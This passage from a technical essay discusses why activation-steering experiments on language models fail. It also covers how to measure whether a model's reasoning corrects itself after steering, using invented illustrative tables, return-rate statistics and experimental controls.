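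Weak steering can have no measurable effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), steering at strengths of up to 8.6% of the stream's typical length produced no consistent change in how often a model answered truthfully. One of the models gave no truthful answers even without steering, so the test could only have detected an increase for that model. In some of Liu and Sreedhar's follow-up tests, which targeted the final answer, the model's predictions on the prompt barely changed, so that steering may also have been too weak.

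They may also have missed the right layer, since they tried only four of the model's 32. Wu and colleagues steered Qwen3 models toward concepts such as Paris and checked whether each vector had a specific effect. At a layer and strength chosen by hand, 25% of the concepts passed this test in Qwen3-4B. When they chose the layer and strength on one group of concepts and tested those settings on another, 79% passed. The two tests used different sets of concepts, so the size of the improvement is approximate, but failure at one setting is weak evidence that steering would fail at others.

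Steering can fail even at the layer where a probe works best. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B where a non-linear probe could read five kinds of facts, but steering had no effect.

Timing is another possibility. The vector came from activations before the trace began, but Liu and Sreedhar found that a linear probe can separate the bias better at some points in the trace than at others. A direction that captures the bias at the start may represent something else several hundred tokens later. Varying the steering strength or direction with the text might work better.

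Finally, the model may use the bias along a different direction from the probe's, or in a form that no single direction captures. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) cautions that the direction a probe uses to predict correctness may not be the best for steering. On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.002) between a probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on it.

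Similar failures occur when a model has little or no written reasoning in which to correct itself. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B for only two whole numbers: a wager of up to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The scenarios described earlier gains or losses that were either settled or still open, a difference that affects how much risk people take. The researchers could read this difference from the activations, so they steered along it. The median change in both answers was zero at all five steering strengths, and the average wager rose slightly whether they steered toward "settled" or toward "open".

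Sibling models can also differ in this way without any reasoning training. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) steered models to judge arguments by their logic rather than their believability. This raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 58% to 74%, but steering at a constant strength didn't work on Llama 3.2 3B. Neither is a reasoning model, so a gap like the one between Llama and R1-Distill can arise without self-correction.

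### Checking the choice partway through

*When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) separates three questions that steering studies often treat as one: whether the activations contain the information, whether the vector changes it, and whether that change affects the output. To show a return, researchers must also find that the vector changes the model's choice at one point in the trace and that the change is gone by the end.

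They could look for this by making the model answer early. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model growing portions of a trace and measures the probability of each answer letter after each portion. Applied to the lottery, the method might give these average probabilities of choosing the $5, all invented:

| Share of the trace shown | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
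|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20% | 16% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Steering that failed | 21% | 15% | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| Steering followed by returns | 50% | 65% | 55% | 25% | 10% |
| Steering that lasted | 50% | 65% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

Failed steering and real returns end on the same number but differ at the 25% and 50% points. If lure answers from Liu and Sreedhar's distilled model rose temporarily, and rose more under stronger steering, that would be good reason to think the model corrected itself.

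Researchers would have to decide whether to keep the vector on when they ask for these early answers. Leaving it on measures what the steered model would answer if it stopped there. Turning it off and having the model reread the text tests the effect of the text alone, as transplanting a trace does. If the early answers change only when the vector is on, the vector may be pushing the answer directly without affecting the reasoning.

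### A return rate and its baseline

A simpler measure uses the answers that the model proposes by itself:

return rate = steered traces that first propose the steered option and end on the unsteered choice / all steered traces that first propose the steered option

Cheng and colleagues' definition of an answer proposal helps to decide when a trace has moved far enough toward the $5. "I should take the $5" counts as a proposal, but "Maybe the $5" and "Let me check whether the $5 is right" don't. The definition excludes traces that lean toward the $5 without proposing it, so the measure will miss some returns.

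The same switch in unsteered runs provides the baseline. Suppose researchers use only prompts where the gamble is the unsteered choice, and get these invented results:

| | No steering | Fear vector |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 400 | 200 |
| First proposal is the $5 | 40 (10%) | 80 (40%) |
| Of those, final answer is the gamble | 12 (30%) | 30 (37.5%) |

The vector clearly had an effect, because the share of traces that first proposed the $5 rose from 10% to 40%. Without that rise, there would be little reason to call any of the later switches a response to steering.

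The return rate is 7.5 percentage points above the baseline. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.375 × 0.625 / 80 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 40) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 points. The gap is smaller than its own standard error, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 40% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −10 to +25 points, so these results can't show whether the fear vector made switching back more common or less common.

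To detect a true gap of 7.5 points with 80% power, researchers would need each group to include about 620 traces that first propose the $5. One in ten unsteered runs does this, so the unsteered group would need about 6,200 runs. The standard error is also too small if many runs share a prompt, since runs on the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

The 30 steered traces still count as returns, because they started on the $5 and ended on the gamble. But a model that leaves the $5 in 30% of ordinary runs can undo some steering just by reconsidering as often as usual. Only a rate clearly above that baseline would suggest that steering triggers extra correction, and even that could be misleading if the two groups contain different prompts.

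Without steering, a model probably proposes the $5 first mainly on prompts where the options are close. A fear vector can also make it do so where the gamble is clearly better, and there the model may be more likely to switch back. Suppose it switches back 20% of the time on close prompts and 60% of the time on clear ones, whether or not the vector is on:

| | Close prompts | Clear prompts | All |
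|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6 of 30 (20%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Fear vector | 9 of 45 (20%) | 21 of 35 (60%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) |

The totals are the same as before, but here the vector doesn't change how often the model switches back. The whole gap arises because the steered group has a larger share of clear prompts.

Comparing the two rates within each prompt would fix this, but many prompts may have too few unsteered traces that start on the $5. Researchers could instead take each steered trace up to its first proposal of the $5 and continue it several times with the vector on and several times with it off. Both sets would then follow the same prompt and opening text.

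### Controls for a study of returns

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Sample each prompt many times without steering | Mistaking a near-tie for the model's own choice |
| Add a random vector of the same length | An effect of disturbing the activations |
| Add an unrelated but meaningful vector of the same length | An effect that many meaningful vectors would produce |
| Test a range of strengths | Mistaking a push that is too weak, or one that breaks the text, for recovery |
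| Have people check the labels from model judges | Returns that exist only in the labels |

Repeated sampling matters most when an unsteered model picks the two options at similar rates. If it gambles in 18 of 20 unsteered runs, its true rate is probably between 70% and 97%. If it gambles in 12 of 20, the range is about 39% to 78%, so the $5 could be its more common choice. Switching back to the gamble would then be weak evidence of a real return. Separate runs should be used to identify the unsteered choice and to measure the baseline, since otherwise the same chance results would affect both.

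In experiments by Ward and colleagues, random noise made a distilled model write "wait" more often, so a random vector is needed as a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows that an unrelated vector can give a different result from a random one. In a Llama model, the vector for the target task had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, while four comparison vectors of the same length ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In a Qwen model, the effect was not specific to the target vector, which scored 0.544, while three vectors built for other purposes scored between 0.612 and 0.665. A random vector scored only 0.175, so with that control alone the effect would have looked specific.

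The unrelated vector in the tool-calling experiments flipped no choices, so the problem doesn't always occur. For returns, researchers should compare vectors on both how often they make the model propose the $5 and how often the model then abandons it.

Vectors of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also used control vectors that changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vectors shifted behaviour by 0.124 on average in the intended direction, while the shift from the controls was near zero. Such a control would suit a study of "wait", since a model may write the word in response to any kind of disturbance.

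A fear vector could also just make the token for one option more likely. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that steering in late layers often worked like directly raising the probability of an answer label. The steering appeared to fix one reasoning failure, but accuracy on another kind of question fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. Randomising which letter stands for the $5, as Cox and colleagues did for "yes", would help to detect this effect.

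Experiments should test finely spaced steering strengths, because *CBMAS* (Ismail, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) argues that small changes in strength can switch a model from one behaviour to another. Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering rose with strength, peaked and then fell as the output degraded. If a model goes back to the gamble at high strength, the steering may therefore be too strong to work.

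Researchers should also report how many outputs they couldn't use. In one group of 216 prompts, Walsh and Barkett found that 106 responses broke the required format at a steering strength of −50. If the vector disrupts traces most where its effect is strongest, discarding the unusable runs leaves the ones it affected least.

Model judges can mistakenly score responses as returns. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect gradual recoveries. It scored 28 of 40 checked responses above 7 out of 10, but a human rater scored only a quarter of those 28 above 5. Some of the responses had never gone off topic, so the judge had counted failed steering as recovery. It also gave high scores to text in other languages and to responses that stayed slightly off topic throughout.

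A human check is still needed when judges agree, because different models can make the same mistake. Five judges agreed 90% to 96% of the time on whether a response contained an open restart, but an explicit phrase such as "let me try again" is much easier to spot than a gradual change.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a return rate. The system that Cheng and colleagues used to find answer proposals had an average precision of 0.89, so about 11% of flagged sentences weren't proposals. At that rate, about nine of the 80 steered traces in the example would never have proposed the $5. If all nine ended on the gamble, the true count would be 21 returns in 71 traces, or 30%. The unsteered baseline would contain errors too, so people should check a sample from both groups without knowing which traces were steered.
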